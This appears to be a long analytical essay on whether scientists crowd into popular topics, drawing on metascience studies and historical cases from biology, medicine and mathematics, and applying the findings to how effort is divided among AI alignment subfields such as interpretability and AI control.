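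Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like these subfields because progress there is quick, tangible and prestigious. They didn't test this, and their company, AE Studio, specialises in neglected approaches, so they have some stake in the conclusion. But most of their respondents thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly.

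Agreement between what researchers do and what they recommend therefore only weakly supports the present division. A mismatch is more informative, and AI control is probably the clearest example. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked it just below applied interpretability, yet it has nine papers in the tracker, 11 people at organisations that the staff list classifies as control organisations, and about 3 percent of the entries in Arb Research's review. Only four experts rated it, and people at companies and government institutes also work on it under other labels. Still, the difficulty of the problem is unlikely to explain the low numbers, because control researchers can experiment on existing models much as interpretability researchers do. Nanda's explanation, that newer areas have worse teaching materials and less publicity, fits better.

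## Whether scientists crowd into popular topics

AI control may be small only because it is newer than interpretability and has had less time to attract people. Decades of records from older sciences can show whether an early lead in popularity fades or lasts. In theory, the lead could fade if scientists seeking prizes avoid crowded topics, as Kitcher describes, or last if scientists seeking citations join them, as Olszewski describes.

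### The pull of large topics

*Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2016) measures how many new papers large topics attract. The group had already found that large topics attract new papers in physics, and extended the test to three other disciplines. Papers in each discipline carry codes from a fixed list of topics, such as "matrix methods" in mathematics. The physics data cover about 390,000 papers on 5,823 topics, and the biomedical data cover nearly 22 million papers on 6,855 topics.

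The test starts by counting the papers that each topic already has. Call this number *k*. Li and colleagues then look at the papers from the following year, or the following month in biomedicine, and calculate

*T*(*k*) = (share of new papers that go to topics of size *k*) / (share of topics that have size *k*)

If topics with 100 papers make up 2 percent of all topics but receive 6 percent of new papers, *T*(100) is 3. *T*(*k*) grows roughly as *k*^α. If α is 0, a topic's size doesn't affect how many new papers it gets. If α is 1, a topic with ten times as many papers gets ten times as many new ones.

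| Discipline | α, top journals | α, other journals | New papers on a topic ten times as large (other journals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.92 | 8.3 times as many |
| Physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 5.4 times as many |
| Economics | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4.4 times as many |
| Biomedicine | 0.33 | 0.45 | 2.8 times as many |

These figures are consistent with crowding, but they could also arise if scientists paid no attention to each other. Suppose one topic can support 100 good papers a year and another only ten, and everyone chooses problems purely on merit. After 20 years, the topics have 2,000 papers and 200. The next year they get another 100 and ten, so α is exactly 1, higher than any value in the table. Li and colleagues accept that the largest topics may be the most valuable, but they can't test this because nobody has a good objective measure of a topic's scientific value.

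The exponents count against the extreme case in which popularity feeds on itself without limit. A physics topic ten times as large as another gets only 5.4 times as many new papers, so it grows about half as fast in percentage terms, and the smaller topic slowly catches up. But a topic's size includes papers from decades ago, and some large topics are probably no longer active. When Li and colleagues counted papers over shorter periods, large topics still attracted more new papers, but the exponents changed. The list of mathematical topics changed in 2000 and 2010, so they analysed each period separately and could count at most about ten years of papers. This may partly explain the high exponent in mathematics, which surprised them because mathematicians often claim to follow their own interests.

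Comparing groups of researchers partly avoids the problem, since a topic should be about equally valuable to science whoever studies it. In physics, mathematics and economics, researchers in China followed large topics more closely than researchers in the United States, Germany or Japan. Li and colleagues speculate that bonuses for each published paper contributed to this, and suggest that a country still building up its research may find it easier to concentrate on topics that are already large. Both explanations could apply to newcomers in alignment, who need papers quickly and have a lot to catch up on.

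The data only weakly support Olszewski's model. If popular topics bring citations, the most cited papers should be more concentrated in large topics than other papers are. Li and colleagues found such a trend in mathematics but no clear pattern elsewhere. Papers in the top journals were also less concentrated in large topics, perhaps because the best researchers choose topics more independently or because editors prefer variety.

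### Importance and ease of study in human genetics

Measuring distortion requires a way to judge topics that doesn't depend on their popularity. Biologists have this for the roughly 20,000 human genes that code for proteins. They can check how rarely people carry a broken version of a gene, since the gene probably does something vital if very few people do. They can also use genome-wide association studies, which scan the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a particular disease or trait. Both methods cover all genes, whether or not researchers have taken an interest in them.

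*Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compared these measures with the number of papers on each gene. The most studied genes were about three to five times as likely as the least studied genes to show signs of importance, but received about 13 times as much attention. Stoeger and colleagues conclude that research concentrates disproportionately on genes that are already well studied.

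However, a disproportionate share can still be the right one. Suppose the most studied genes really are three to five times as valuable to work on. If each doubling of effort on a gene brings the same amount of progress, the best division gives them three to five times as much attention, and 13 times is far too much. If progress grows with the square root of effort, as in the invented field of 100 researchers, returns diminish more slowly and the best division gives them nine to 25 times as much, so 13 times would be about right. An outside measure of importance is therefore not enough to show distortion without a rough idea of how quickly returns diminish.

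To study why some genes attract more attention than others, Stoeger and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the number of papers on a gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological characteristics. The predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the real one, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Using just 15 of the characteristics gave a correlation of 0.61. Biologists had suspected that all 15 affected how easily they could study a gene with traditional methods. For example, a protein is easier to work with if cells make a lot of it. But four of the 15 concern how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, which may reflect its importance as well as its ease of study.

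Funding followed a similar pattern. Stoeger and colleagues predicted how much the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent on each gene. Predictions based on a gene's characteristics and the dates when scientists first reported its counterparts in other species had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding 3,176 features that recorded known links between genes and diseases raised the correlation only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. Even 0.43 may be too high, because scientists find more disease links for the genes they study most. NIH grants for innovative and exploratory research were about as concentrated on a few genes as the literature as a whole, in which 5 percent of genes account for half of the papers.

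### A head start that lasted

The 16 percent of genes that scientists had reported by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015. In families of similar genes, such as AKT1 and AKT2, the first member tends to have more papers than the second. This looks like the effect of a head start, though scientists may have found the first member sooner because it was easier to study or more important.

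The Human Genome Project gave biologists a nearly complete list of genes around the turn of the millennium, yet Stoeger and colleagues found that attention to genes has remained as uneven as before. By their measure, 27 percent of genes have received less attention in total than one paper devoted to a single gene would give. Data that could help someone plan an experiment already exist for 83 percent of these genes. At the recent rate, scientists would still need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

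One neglected gene, C1orf106, has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. It also turned up often in large experiments that compared gene activity. But nobody followed up on these findings until shortly before 2018, when experiments on the gene itself showed that it helps regulate the junctions between cells in the body's linings.

In *Human genes*, a commentary on this work, Dunham (2018) calls the pattern a street light effect, using the same joke as Wentworth. The joke doesn't quite fit, because it assumes that the searcher can see only under the light, while biologists now have methods and data for many of the neglected genes. Most of them still study the same genes their predecessors did.

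More recent evidence suggests that some of the neglect may be sensible. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most studied genes with 500 drawn at random from those ranked below 10,000th. The less studied genes were typically about a quarter as active and more often confined to particular tissues. They also tended to have evolved more recently, which can leave biologists without a close counterpart to study in mice or flies. Across more than 17,000 genes, the number of papers on a gene was more strongly associated with its activity than with its age or confinement to particular tissues.

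This could mean researchers neglect many of these genes because they are less tractable. Evolution has also allowed their proteins to change more freely, so losing or altering them may matter less. Genes linked to rare diseases had fewer papers too, and those diseases affect fewer people. But Eswaran and colleagues didn't measure how much progress scientists make when they do study a neglected gene, which would be the best evidence of tractability.

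Difficulty also doesn't explain why researchers pass over neglected genes that their experiments have already found. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline between genome-wide assays* examines experiments that measure thousands of genes at once and often pick out little-studied ones. When researchers summarise and write up the results, they shift their attention to better-known genes, and later studies do the same. The researchers may have good reasons, since they can say more about what a familiar gene's behaviour means. But they already have evidence that a neglected gene is involved, so they can't be overlooking it merely because their methods fail to detect it.

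Career incentives may contribute to this. Stoeger and colleagues found that junior scientists who had published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to go on to lead their own research. The difference between those who worked on moderately popular genes and those who worked on the most popular ones was much smaller. The scientists who chose obscure genes may have differed in other ways, such as the prestige of their laboratories. Still, the pattern suggests that choosing a very obscure topic is risky for a young researcher, but that avoiding the most popular topics does little harm.

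### Repetition and risk in biomedical chemistry

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) studied crowding among combinations of chemicals in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*. They built a network from about 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever they appeared in the same article. From 1983 to 2008, 85.8 percent of the links in new articles repeated earlier ones. Another 12.4 percent joined two known chemicals for the first time, and 1.8 percent involved a chemical that was new to the network.

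These shares barely changed, even though opportunities to try something new seemed to grow. In 1983 there were 22 untried pairs of chemicals for every known link, and by 2008 there were 188. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists are not taking full advantage of these opportunities, even if they could safely dismiss most of the untried pairs.

The ratio of 188 to one overstates how much scientists crowd into popular topics. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, so the 181,078 chemicals in the 2008 network form about 16 billion pairs. No realistic number of scientists could keep up with that growth, and most pairs are presumably uninteresting. Repeating a link is also useful if it tests an earlier result or explains how two chemicals interact. The stable shares therefore show that chemists mostly build on what they know, but not that they do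 so too much.

The data on citations help to explain why scientists prefer safer projects. Articles that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations. Those with a new link between known chemicals received 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible also has to consider the chance of publishing nothing. If *p* is the chance that a project leads to a publication, a project on a new link has the higher expected reward only if

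*p*(new) × 11.00 > *p*(repeat) × 8.38

which means that it must succeed at least 76 percent as often as a safe one. For a new chemical, the threshold is 65 percent. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed so often, but failed projects leave no trace in their data, so this is a judgement and not a measurement.

Scientists do take some risks, and Foster and colleagues think many hope for exceptional recognition. Winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals and new links more often than other authors. But a small chance of a prize many years later probably means less to someone who, like Wentworth's Alice, must soon ask for another grant.

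### Comparing scientists with a better search

These figures describe what scientists do but don't show how much faster they could have made progress. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this by comparing biomedical researchers' typical strategy with thousands of simulated alternatives. They treated a chemical as important if it had many links in the network, and a problem as difficult if it joined chemicals that were far apart. The typical strategy was to work close to important chemicals, and scientists followed it more closely over time.

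Philip Ball describes the comparison in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*. The researchers considered a strategy more efficient if it needed fewer experiments to find a given share of the links that scientists now know about.

Scientists' typical strategy did well at first but poorly once a network was mature. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the more efficient strategies took more risks and tried more distant combinations as time went on, the opposite of what scientists did. Andrey Rzhetsky explained that concentrating on a small part of the network works in a new field, where many experiments have a good chance of finding something, but that each discovery there later takes much more effort. The simulations also indicated that publishing failed experiments would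 speed up discovery by sparing other scientists from repeating them.

This study comes closer than the others to measuring distortion, because it compares how scientists divided their effort with alternatives. But it counts a minor link as much as one that leads to a new drug. It also tests each strategy on a network of links that scientists have already found, and a riskier strategy might have found different ones. It is also unclear whether scientists could follow the better strategies, because a simulated researcher can move to an unfamiliar chemical at once, while a real one may need new equipment and years of training.

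The result partly supports both sides of the alignment debate. Working on central, accessible problems may be efficient if the field is at an early stage, a point Benson-Tilsen partly agreed with. But the same habit becomes inefficient as easy discoveries run out, and researchers may not notice when that happens. The run of interpretability papers on sparse autoencoders, which Nanda came to see as a fad, could be a small example.

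### Whether crowding corrects itself

Research on baker's yeast gives a more hopeful picture than research on human genes. *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge* (He and Zhang, 2009) traces three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact. Scientists tended to study important subjects earlier, so a subject's early lead partly reflected its importance. They also preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation. But which subjects were most central changed much more often than chance would predict.

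In human genetics, by contrast, the number of papers on a gene in the 2010s correlated at 0.84 with the number in earlier periods. The different measures may explain some of the contrast. He and Zhang counted discoveries of interactions, and a gene may have only a limited number of those left to find, but scientists can keep publishing papers about a famous gene.

The size of a field may also matter. Stoeger and colleagues cite a bibliometric study of 250 scientific fields, including molecular biology, which found that fields tend to ossify as they publish more papers per year. In smaller fields, popular topics tend to become more popular. If this pattern holds generally, growth alone could make it harder for new topics to displace established ones.

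James Evans, who worked on both studies of biomedical chemistry, thinks fast communication contributes to crowding. He argues in *A crowded frontier* that when scientists hear about the same advances quickly, they gather at the same frontier and imagine the same combinations of ideas. Mandler's model of herding supports a similar conclusion.

Poor communication between groups can also narrow research. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* examines how scientists combine known facts about compounds, genes and diseases. Scientists connected only a small percentage of the available facts, and combined facts faster when they were close together in the citation network. The study attributes this partly to the influence of earlier discoveries on later ones, although some of the missing combinations may not work. These findings are compatible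 with Evans's argument if scientists read the same papers as their close colleagues and few other papers.

### What applies to alignment

Alignment is too small a field for most of these methods. Li and colleagues could compare thousands of topics, while the tracker of conference papers has 17 safety subfields. With so few, any estimate of how strongly large subfields attract new papers would be very uncertain.

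Comparing attention with importance is more useful, even though alignment has nothing like a genome scan. The tracker lists 73 times as many papers on interpretability as on AI control, and Arb Research's review has about nine times as many entries. If progress grows with the square root of the number of papers, the tracker's ratio would be right only if interpretability were about 8.5 times as valuable to work on as AI control, and the review's ratio only if it were about three times as valuable. If each doubling of the number of papers brings the same progress, interpretability would have to be 73 or about nine times as valuable.

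O'Brien and colleagues surveyed experts, who rated applied interpretability and control as similarly important. That is weak evidence, but someone who defends the present ratio should be able to explain why interpretability is at least three times as valuable. This kind of comparison is much less informative for agent foundations, because people disagree widely about its importance and tractability.

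It is plausible that early popularity gives an alignment topic a lasting advantage, but it is too soon to observe one. In the tracker's data, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness only in 2023, whereas the human genes that dominated the literature in 2015 had often been familiar for more than two decades. Alignment researchers also publish far fewer papers than molecular biologists, so the field may still be too small for popular topics to be hard to displace.

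The finding about junior biologists may carry over better to alignment, because newcomers in both fields need others to recognise their work. If the same pattern holds, a newcomer who chooses AI control over interpretability might lose very little, since employers know the subfield and can judge its experiments. Someone who chooses agent foundations could face a larger penalty. MATS and other programmes could check this by comparing their former fellows' careers a few years later, if they account for differences in experience between those who chose each subfield.

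Individual decisions also have much more influence in a small field. One new group the size of MIRI's former team could more than double the listed staff in agent foundations. In biomedicine, thousands of laboratories would have to change what they study before the overall pattern changed much.

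## Four historical cases from biology, medicine and mathematics

Paper counts can show that scientists crowded into a topic, but they rarely show why a student chose it or whether the choice looked wise 30 years later. Participants and historians have left good accounts of both for a few fields. Critics of cancer and Alzheimer's research have complained that accessible work displaced more important work. Phage, the viruses that infect bacteria, gave newcomers an easy start in genetics, many of whom later moved to harder problems. People left foliation theory, a branch of geometry, because they thought it had little left for them to do.

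### Cancer genes and "do-able" problems

Until the mid-1970s, nobody could test a theory of cancer by experimenting on human genes. Researchers studied hormones, chemicals, radiation, viruses and inbred mice instead. Molecular biologists then learned to join DNA from different species, copy it in bacteria and read its sequence. By the early 1980s, some of them were working with tumour virus researchers to promote the oncogene theory, which holds that normal cells contain genes that can turn into cancer genes.

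The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed and observed cancer researchers until 1986 for *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988). She thinks the methods and the theory spread so quickly because they came as a package. Laboratories could use the theory to choose a gene and interpret the result, and the methods to manipulate it. From 1982 they could buy a manual of step-by-step recipes, and they could order material for detecting oncogenes by mail for little more than the cost of shipping. Walter Gilbert, who shared a Nobel Prize for a way of sequencing DNA, tested the method by giving it to a student who had never sequenced anything. The student worked out about 1,000 letters of a small ring of DNA in seven months, then finished the ring and a thesis in another six. A few years later, machines did this work routinely.

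In *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Fujimura argued that a problem is "do-able" when scientists can fit their work together at three levels: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider world of funders, employers and colleagues. A laboratory may lack the equipment for a sound experiment, or have the equipment but no funding. Oncogene problems fitted at all three levels. Do-ability in this sense is close to ease of entry, because solving a do-able problem need not bring a cure any closer.

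The people Fujimura met were frank about this. One student moved from immunology to studying an oncogene after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." A researcher said the obvious steps were to identify a protein, then clone and sequence its gene, but admitted that this might not solve the cancer problem. A senior scientist complained that new assistant professors need data quickly to win a grant, so they add a little to a crowded topic and avoid the fundamental questions. Wentworth made much the same point 36 years later with the story of Bob.

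Many established tumour virologists also turned to oncogenes after a critical review in 1974 and later budget cuts put their own programme in trouble. The director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the main American funder of cancer research, told Fujimura that he could explain oncogenes to Congress much more easily than molecular genetics. Fujimura thinks that by 1984 people were joining oncogene research mainly because so many others had.

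The NIH recorded 54 oncogene projects costing $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 costing $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the NIH only introduced the category in 1983. But NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew twelvefold between 1977 and 1987. The oncogene spending in 1987 equalled only about 8 percent of the National Cancer Institute's budget.

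It is harder to say what cancer research lost. Fujimura thinks quick oncogene results drew attention away from cell biology. The NCI cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in the six years to 1983. But much of that cut must have come before oncogenes were a large expense, and the director said some of the work was no longer necessary. Memorial Sloan-Kettering, the country's largest cancer centre, moved from immunology towards molecular biology.

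Later medicine supports a good deal of the theory, although the single cure that some supporters hoped for never came. J. Michael Bishop (2003), one of the theory's founders, summarised the genetic understanding of cancer for general readers in *What Causes Cancer*. By then the theory had also led to drugs. Trastuzumab, which American regulators approved in 1998, blocks the protein that an oncogene produces in some breast cancers. Imatinib followed in 2001 and turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a disease that usually killed people within several years into one that most patients live with. Some drugs took much longer to develop, and although scientists found mutated RAS genes in human tumours in 1982, the first drug aimed at one of them won approval only in 2021.

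Some of the most important recent cancer drugs came from immunology, the subject that Sloan-Kettering had moved away from. These drugs release natural brakes on the immune system, and the first reached patients in 2011. Their success suggests that the bandwagon pulled people in the wrong direction, though immunologists found these brakes partly by cloning genes, so they benefited from the new methods without needing the oncogene theory.

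Fujimura explains how the theory won support but doesn't judge whether it was true. Many biologists would presumably reply that it won support because the evidence kept improving, and both explanations could be right. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* criticizes her later book on the subject for leaving out the patients and taking no moral view of how some kinds of research become priorities. Her interviews are good evidence of why people joined the field, but she didn't try to judge whether too many did. The drugs don't show that either, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved on other problems.

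### The phage group

Half an hour after a phage infects a bacterium, about 200 new phages emerge. Each can leave a clear spot in a layer of bacteria, so researchers can count phages by eye. Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist who had moved into biology, saw this as a way to find out what genes are and how they copy themselves.

Delbrück also made the subject easier to join. According to the biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, most researchers worked with phages they had isolated themselves, which made results almost impossible to compare. In 1944 he negotiated an agreement to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. The next year he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, with an entrance test on large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions. It ran every summer for 26 years and taught more than 400 people.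 Of about 130 who took one of the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, though some might have done so anyway. Until 1953, about as many recruits came from biology as from the physical sciences.

Some phages lie dormant inside a bacterium for generations instead of killing it, which biologists call lysogeny. The group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their plans for molecular biology, according to *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group* (Arun, 2024), a review of Summers's history. André Lwoff took up the subject in Paris around 1949, and research there helped François Jacob and Jacques Monod explain how cells switch genes on and off. The omission probably did limited harm, but only because a second group was interested in lysogeny.

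By 1952, phage researchers had shown that the virus injects its DNA into a bacterium and leaves its protein coat behind, which was strong evidence that genes consist of DNA. A year later James Watson, one of them, worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. Many phage researchers eventually moved to harder problems. *Deep Reads* (Chisholm, 2014) describes a "diaspora" in the mid-1960s, when they began to study development, the nervous system and behaviour. Seymour Benzer turned to behaviour in fruit flies, Sydney Brenner to a tiny worm that is now a standard laboratory animal, and George Streisinger to the zebrafish.

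Some researchers left because they thought the phage problems were running out or had too many people working on them. Gunther Stent trained as a physical chemist, joined Delbrück in 1948 and switched to studying the nervous system of leeches in the late 1960s, according to *One hundred years of excellence*. By the early 1970s he had declared molecular biology nearly dead, according to *Wesley J. Thompson (1947–2019)*, a tribute to one of his students. David Hogness, who worked on a phage called lambda, recalls in *Hogness at one hundred* that about one laboratory was working on it for every 1,000 letters of its DNA. At the same density, the human genome would need three million laboratories. Hogness later switched to fruit flies.

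Their skills made it easier to leave, because people who had learned to find and analyse phage mutants could take the same approach to flies and worms. The course also kept changing. *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* (Johnston) describes the arrival of gene cloning by the mid-1970s. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy credits the course and its successors with giving generations of scientists hands-on practice in new methods, which often let scientists work on questions that nobody could answer before.

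Money and patronage also mattered. As *The paradox of the phage group* (Creager, 2010) explains, charities concerned with polio and cancer supported virus research, and phages are viruses. In 1952 Watson's fellowship ended early because he wanted to leave Copenhagen for Cambridge, where he met Crick. A polio charity gave him another, thanks to Delbrück's strong backing. A newcomer without such a patron might have had to stay in Copenhagen. Many of the later moves came about 20 years after the first course, when Stent, for one, had long been on the faculty at Berkeley. Researchers who expect advanced AI soon may not have that much time.

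Historians disagree about how much credit the group deserves for molecular biology. Olby (1990) recounts in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* that Stent called the group the field's main source, while John Kendrew added a second, the British researchers who worked out the shapes of large molecules. Biochemists felt that historians had ignored them. Olby points out that most of the founders hadn't trained as physicists, and thinks the only physicists with a major influence were those who immersed themselves in biology.

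The phage researchers may also have changed fields later more because of their ambitions than their training. Crick never took the phage course, yet *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* describes how he repeatedly entered young fields and left once he thought they were well enough organised.

### How foliation theory emptied

A foliation fills a space with layers that lie side by side, like the pages of a book. Circles can cover the surface of a doughnut in this way, but not the surface of a ball, where the lines of latitude shrink to points at the poles. Mathematicians wanted to know which spaces, including those with three or more dimensions, have foliations. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) explains that when William Thurston entered the field as a graduate student, they had constructed foliations of particular spaces. The field was then attracting several kinds of mathematician.

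Thurston soon proved a general test for whether a space has a foliation, and he proved other theorems faster than he could write them down. Within a couple of years, people began to leave the field. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalls that they advised each other to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and told him as a compliment that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and Thurston soon turned to other subjects too.

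Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained and that people could probably have answered them. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared and included cryptic remarks he never explained. Newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. He also came to think he had been wrong to assume that other mathematicians only wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

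*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) largely supports Thurston's account. In the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the field, he had called for more work, especially with the more geometric methods of earlier researchers, because his method produced foliations that were hard to picture. Much later, Gaël Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and proved that a famous theorem about foliations in three dimensions doesn't extend to higher ones. This is decent evidence that there was more to find, but it doesn't show how much the field lost when people left, since they may have done equally good work elsewhere. Thurston thought that important developments in neighbouring areas would have come much sooner if more people had stayed.

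His next subject was three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of spaces. This time he concentrated on teaching people how to think about the subject. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he already knew, which gave others a chance to get credit. By 1994 many mathematicians understood the basic concepts, and the subject was thriving.

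This approach also had drawbacks. Thurston received almost no feedback on the papers containing the main parts of his proof, and few people worked through the harder sections of his notes until much later. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture by a very different method, so the final proof wasn't simply a product of the community Thurston built. The comparison between the two subjects also rests mostly on one man's memory. Three-dimensional spaces may have been a richer subject, and Thurston changed both his writing and how he shared credit, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

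If a subfield struggles to recruit because it is hard to learn, better introductions should help, and Dovetail's early fellows have tried to provide them by writing explainers. If newcomers stay away because they think a few experts will solve everything first, someone has to show them problems they could solve themselves. Even that might not be enough. Thurston thought mathematicians would probably prove more theorems if they spread out more evenly, but that most of them follow fads because they don't like to be lonely and want colleagues who share their excitement.

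### The amyloid dispute

Critics of Alzheimer's research complain that people stayed with one idea for too long. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques, clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta, and tangles of another protein, tau. In 1991, researchers found that mutations in the gene for amyloid's parent protein can cause a rare inherited form of the disease. A year later, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid cascade hypothesis, in which a build-up of amyloid comes first and leads to the tangles, the loss of brain cells and dementia.

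This gave researchers a lot to do. They could breed mice with the human mutations, watch plaques form and test whether a drug removed them. Companies could try to block the enzymes that produce amyloid or design antibodies to clear it. But the mice don't develop the full human disease, and a large trial in patients takes years. Researchers could therefore find out whether a drug removed plaques much sooner than they could find out whether removing them helped anyone.

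In 2019, after several amyloid drugs had failed in large trials, Sharon Begley reported in the medical news outlet *STAT* that scientists with other theories, such as infections, inflammation and problems with the brain's blood supply, had struggled for decades to get grants, publish papers and find jobs. Some of them blamed a "cabal" of amyloid supporters. Critics also cite a prominent 2006 paper on one form of amyloid, which *Nature* retracted in 2024 because of manipulated images. The main evidence for the amyloid hypothesis is older and doesn't depend on that paper, so the retraction does limited damage to it.

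Defenders rely mainly on genetics. People with Down syndrome usually have an extra copy of the gene for the protein from which amyloid is formed, and most develop Alzheimer's if they live long enough. A rare variant of the same gene, identified in Iceland in 2012, reduces amyloid production and seems to protect people from the disease. Defenders also argue that the failed drugs removed too little amyloid or were given too late. That argument could have been used to excuse any failure, but trials of two newer antibodies that remove most of the plaques tested it properly in people with early symptoms.

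| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Results announced | 2022 | 2023 |
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Length of trial | 18 months | About 17.5 months |
| Average decline on placebo, on an 18-point scale | 1.66 | 2.42 |
| Average decline on the drug | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Reduction in decline | 27% | 29% |
| Brain swelling or fluid on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

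If patients decline at a steady rate, either drug delays the disease by about five months over the course of its trial. Critics think a difference of about half a point is too small for patients or doctors to notice, and not worth the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. Defenders expect the benefit to grow with longer treatment.

Another antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two large trials in 2022, after removing less amyloid than expected. In 2025, researchers reported that it seemed to halve the risk of symptoms in people with inherited mutations who had started taking it before symptoms appeared and continued for about eight years. But there were only 22 such people, and the follow-up had no placebo group. Alternatives to targeting amyloid have also disappointed. Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug that some researchers hoped would help by reducing inflammation, didn't slow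 the disease in two trials with about 3,800 people, reported in November 2025.

These results make it very likely that amyloid contributes to the disease, but a hypothesis can be right and still receive too large a share of a field's effort. The genetic evidence justified a lot of work on amyloid in the 1990s. It is much less clear that it justified repeated trials of similar drugs while other ideas were underfunded. Semaglutide's failure is only weak evidence against those ideas, partly because the drug was a test of just one of them and partly because researchers had spent less time developing them.

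### What separates the four cases

Two differences seem to matter most for recruitment: what the accessible work had in common with the important problem, and whether newcomers could leave.

| Case | What the accessible work shared with the important problem | Could newcomers leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Oncogenes | Gene-cloning methods that other cancer researchers also needed | Fairly easily, because universities and companies wanted people with these skills |
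| Phage | Methods of genetics, and people who had wanted to understand genes from the start | Yes, though often after many years |
| Foliations | Geometry that Thurston used again for three-dimensional spaces | Yes, and in Thurston's view too many did |
| Amyloid | Brain scans and trial methods that can also test other drugs | With difficulty, if Begley's sources are right |

Shared methods were most useful when they helped answer questions that people outside the subfield were asking. Immunologists used gene cloning for their own questions, and Benzer did the same with phage genetics. Alzheimer's researchers treated clearing plaques as a proxy for helping patients, but for years treatments cleared plaques without helping patients. Interpretability could resemble either case, depending on whether its methods help other alignment researchers or mostly produce better explanations of small models.

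Freedom to leave a field isn't always a benefit. The phage researchers left for problems they considered more important, but mathematicians abandoned foliations partly because they wrongly believed the subject was finished. Researchers also need a reliable idea of what remains to be done, both in their own field and in those they might move to.

These four cases can't show how often any of this happens, and they are not a fair sample. Fujimura studied oncogene research because the bandwagon was already large. The amyloid dispute is well known because so many expensive trials failed. The phage group is famous because its members succeeded, and summer courses whose students got stuck rarely have their histories written. Arun also notes that several earlier histories of the phage group read as tributes to its members.

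In the 1950s Delbrück turned to *Phycomyces*, a fungus that grows towards light, hoping it would help explain the senses as phage had helped explain genes. From 1965 he organised eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, each lasting about two months, and they attracted more than 100 people. He had the same talent for recruiting and the same laboratory as before, and he had again chosen a simple organism. Chisholm writes that Delbrück spent the last quarter century of his career on the fungus "to little avail". A fairer test of easy entry points would start with every such course from one period, before anyone knew which had succeeded, and find out where the students ended up.

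## Whether researchers leave the subfield they started in

Interpretability can train people for other parts of alignment, as phage research did for other parts of biology, only if some of them leave interpretability. Researchers who move to another subfield can lose output, standing or time. People who study science have measured these losses in fields with long publication records. There is much less evidence for alignment, mainly surveys of former fellows and a few personal accounts.

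### What a move costs

The largest study is *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. Hill and colleagues compared the journals each paper cites with the journals its authors had cited over the previous three years. A paper scores 0 if the mix is the same and 1 if nothing overlaps. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4 percent were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2 percent of the papers furthest from it.

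Suppose moving causes this whole gap. A researcher choosing between the two extremes would then do more good by moving only if a success in the new subfield were worth at least 3.4 times as much (7.4 divided by 2.2). Neglectedness alone could sometimes make it worth that much, as in the made-up comparison between problems with 100 people and ten. The penalty may also be temporary, because someone who stays in the new subfield for three years no longer counts as having moved. But citations are a poor measure of progress on alignment, so the factor of 3.4 is only rough.

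People who move also differ from people who stay. A researcher whose work is going badly has more reason to try something else, and might have written weak papers anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that gave people a reason to move however well their work was going. Some researchers had been building on a paper that a journal then retracted, and others turned to COVID-19 when the pandemic began. The penalty appeared in both cases, which makes it much harder to blame the whole gap on weaker researchers. However, people still chose how far to move, and those who turned to COVID-19 were often in a hurry.

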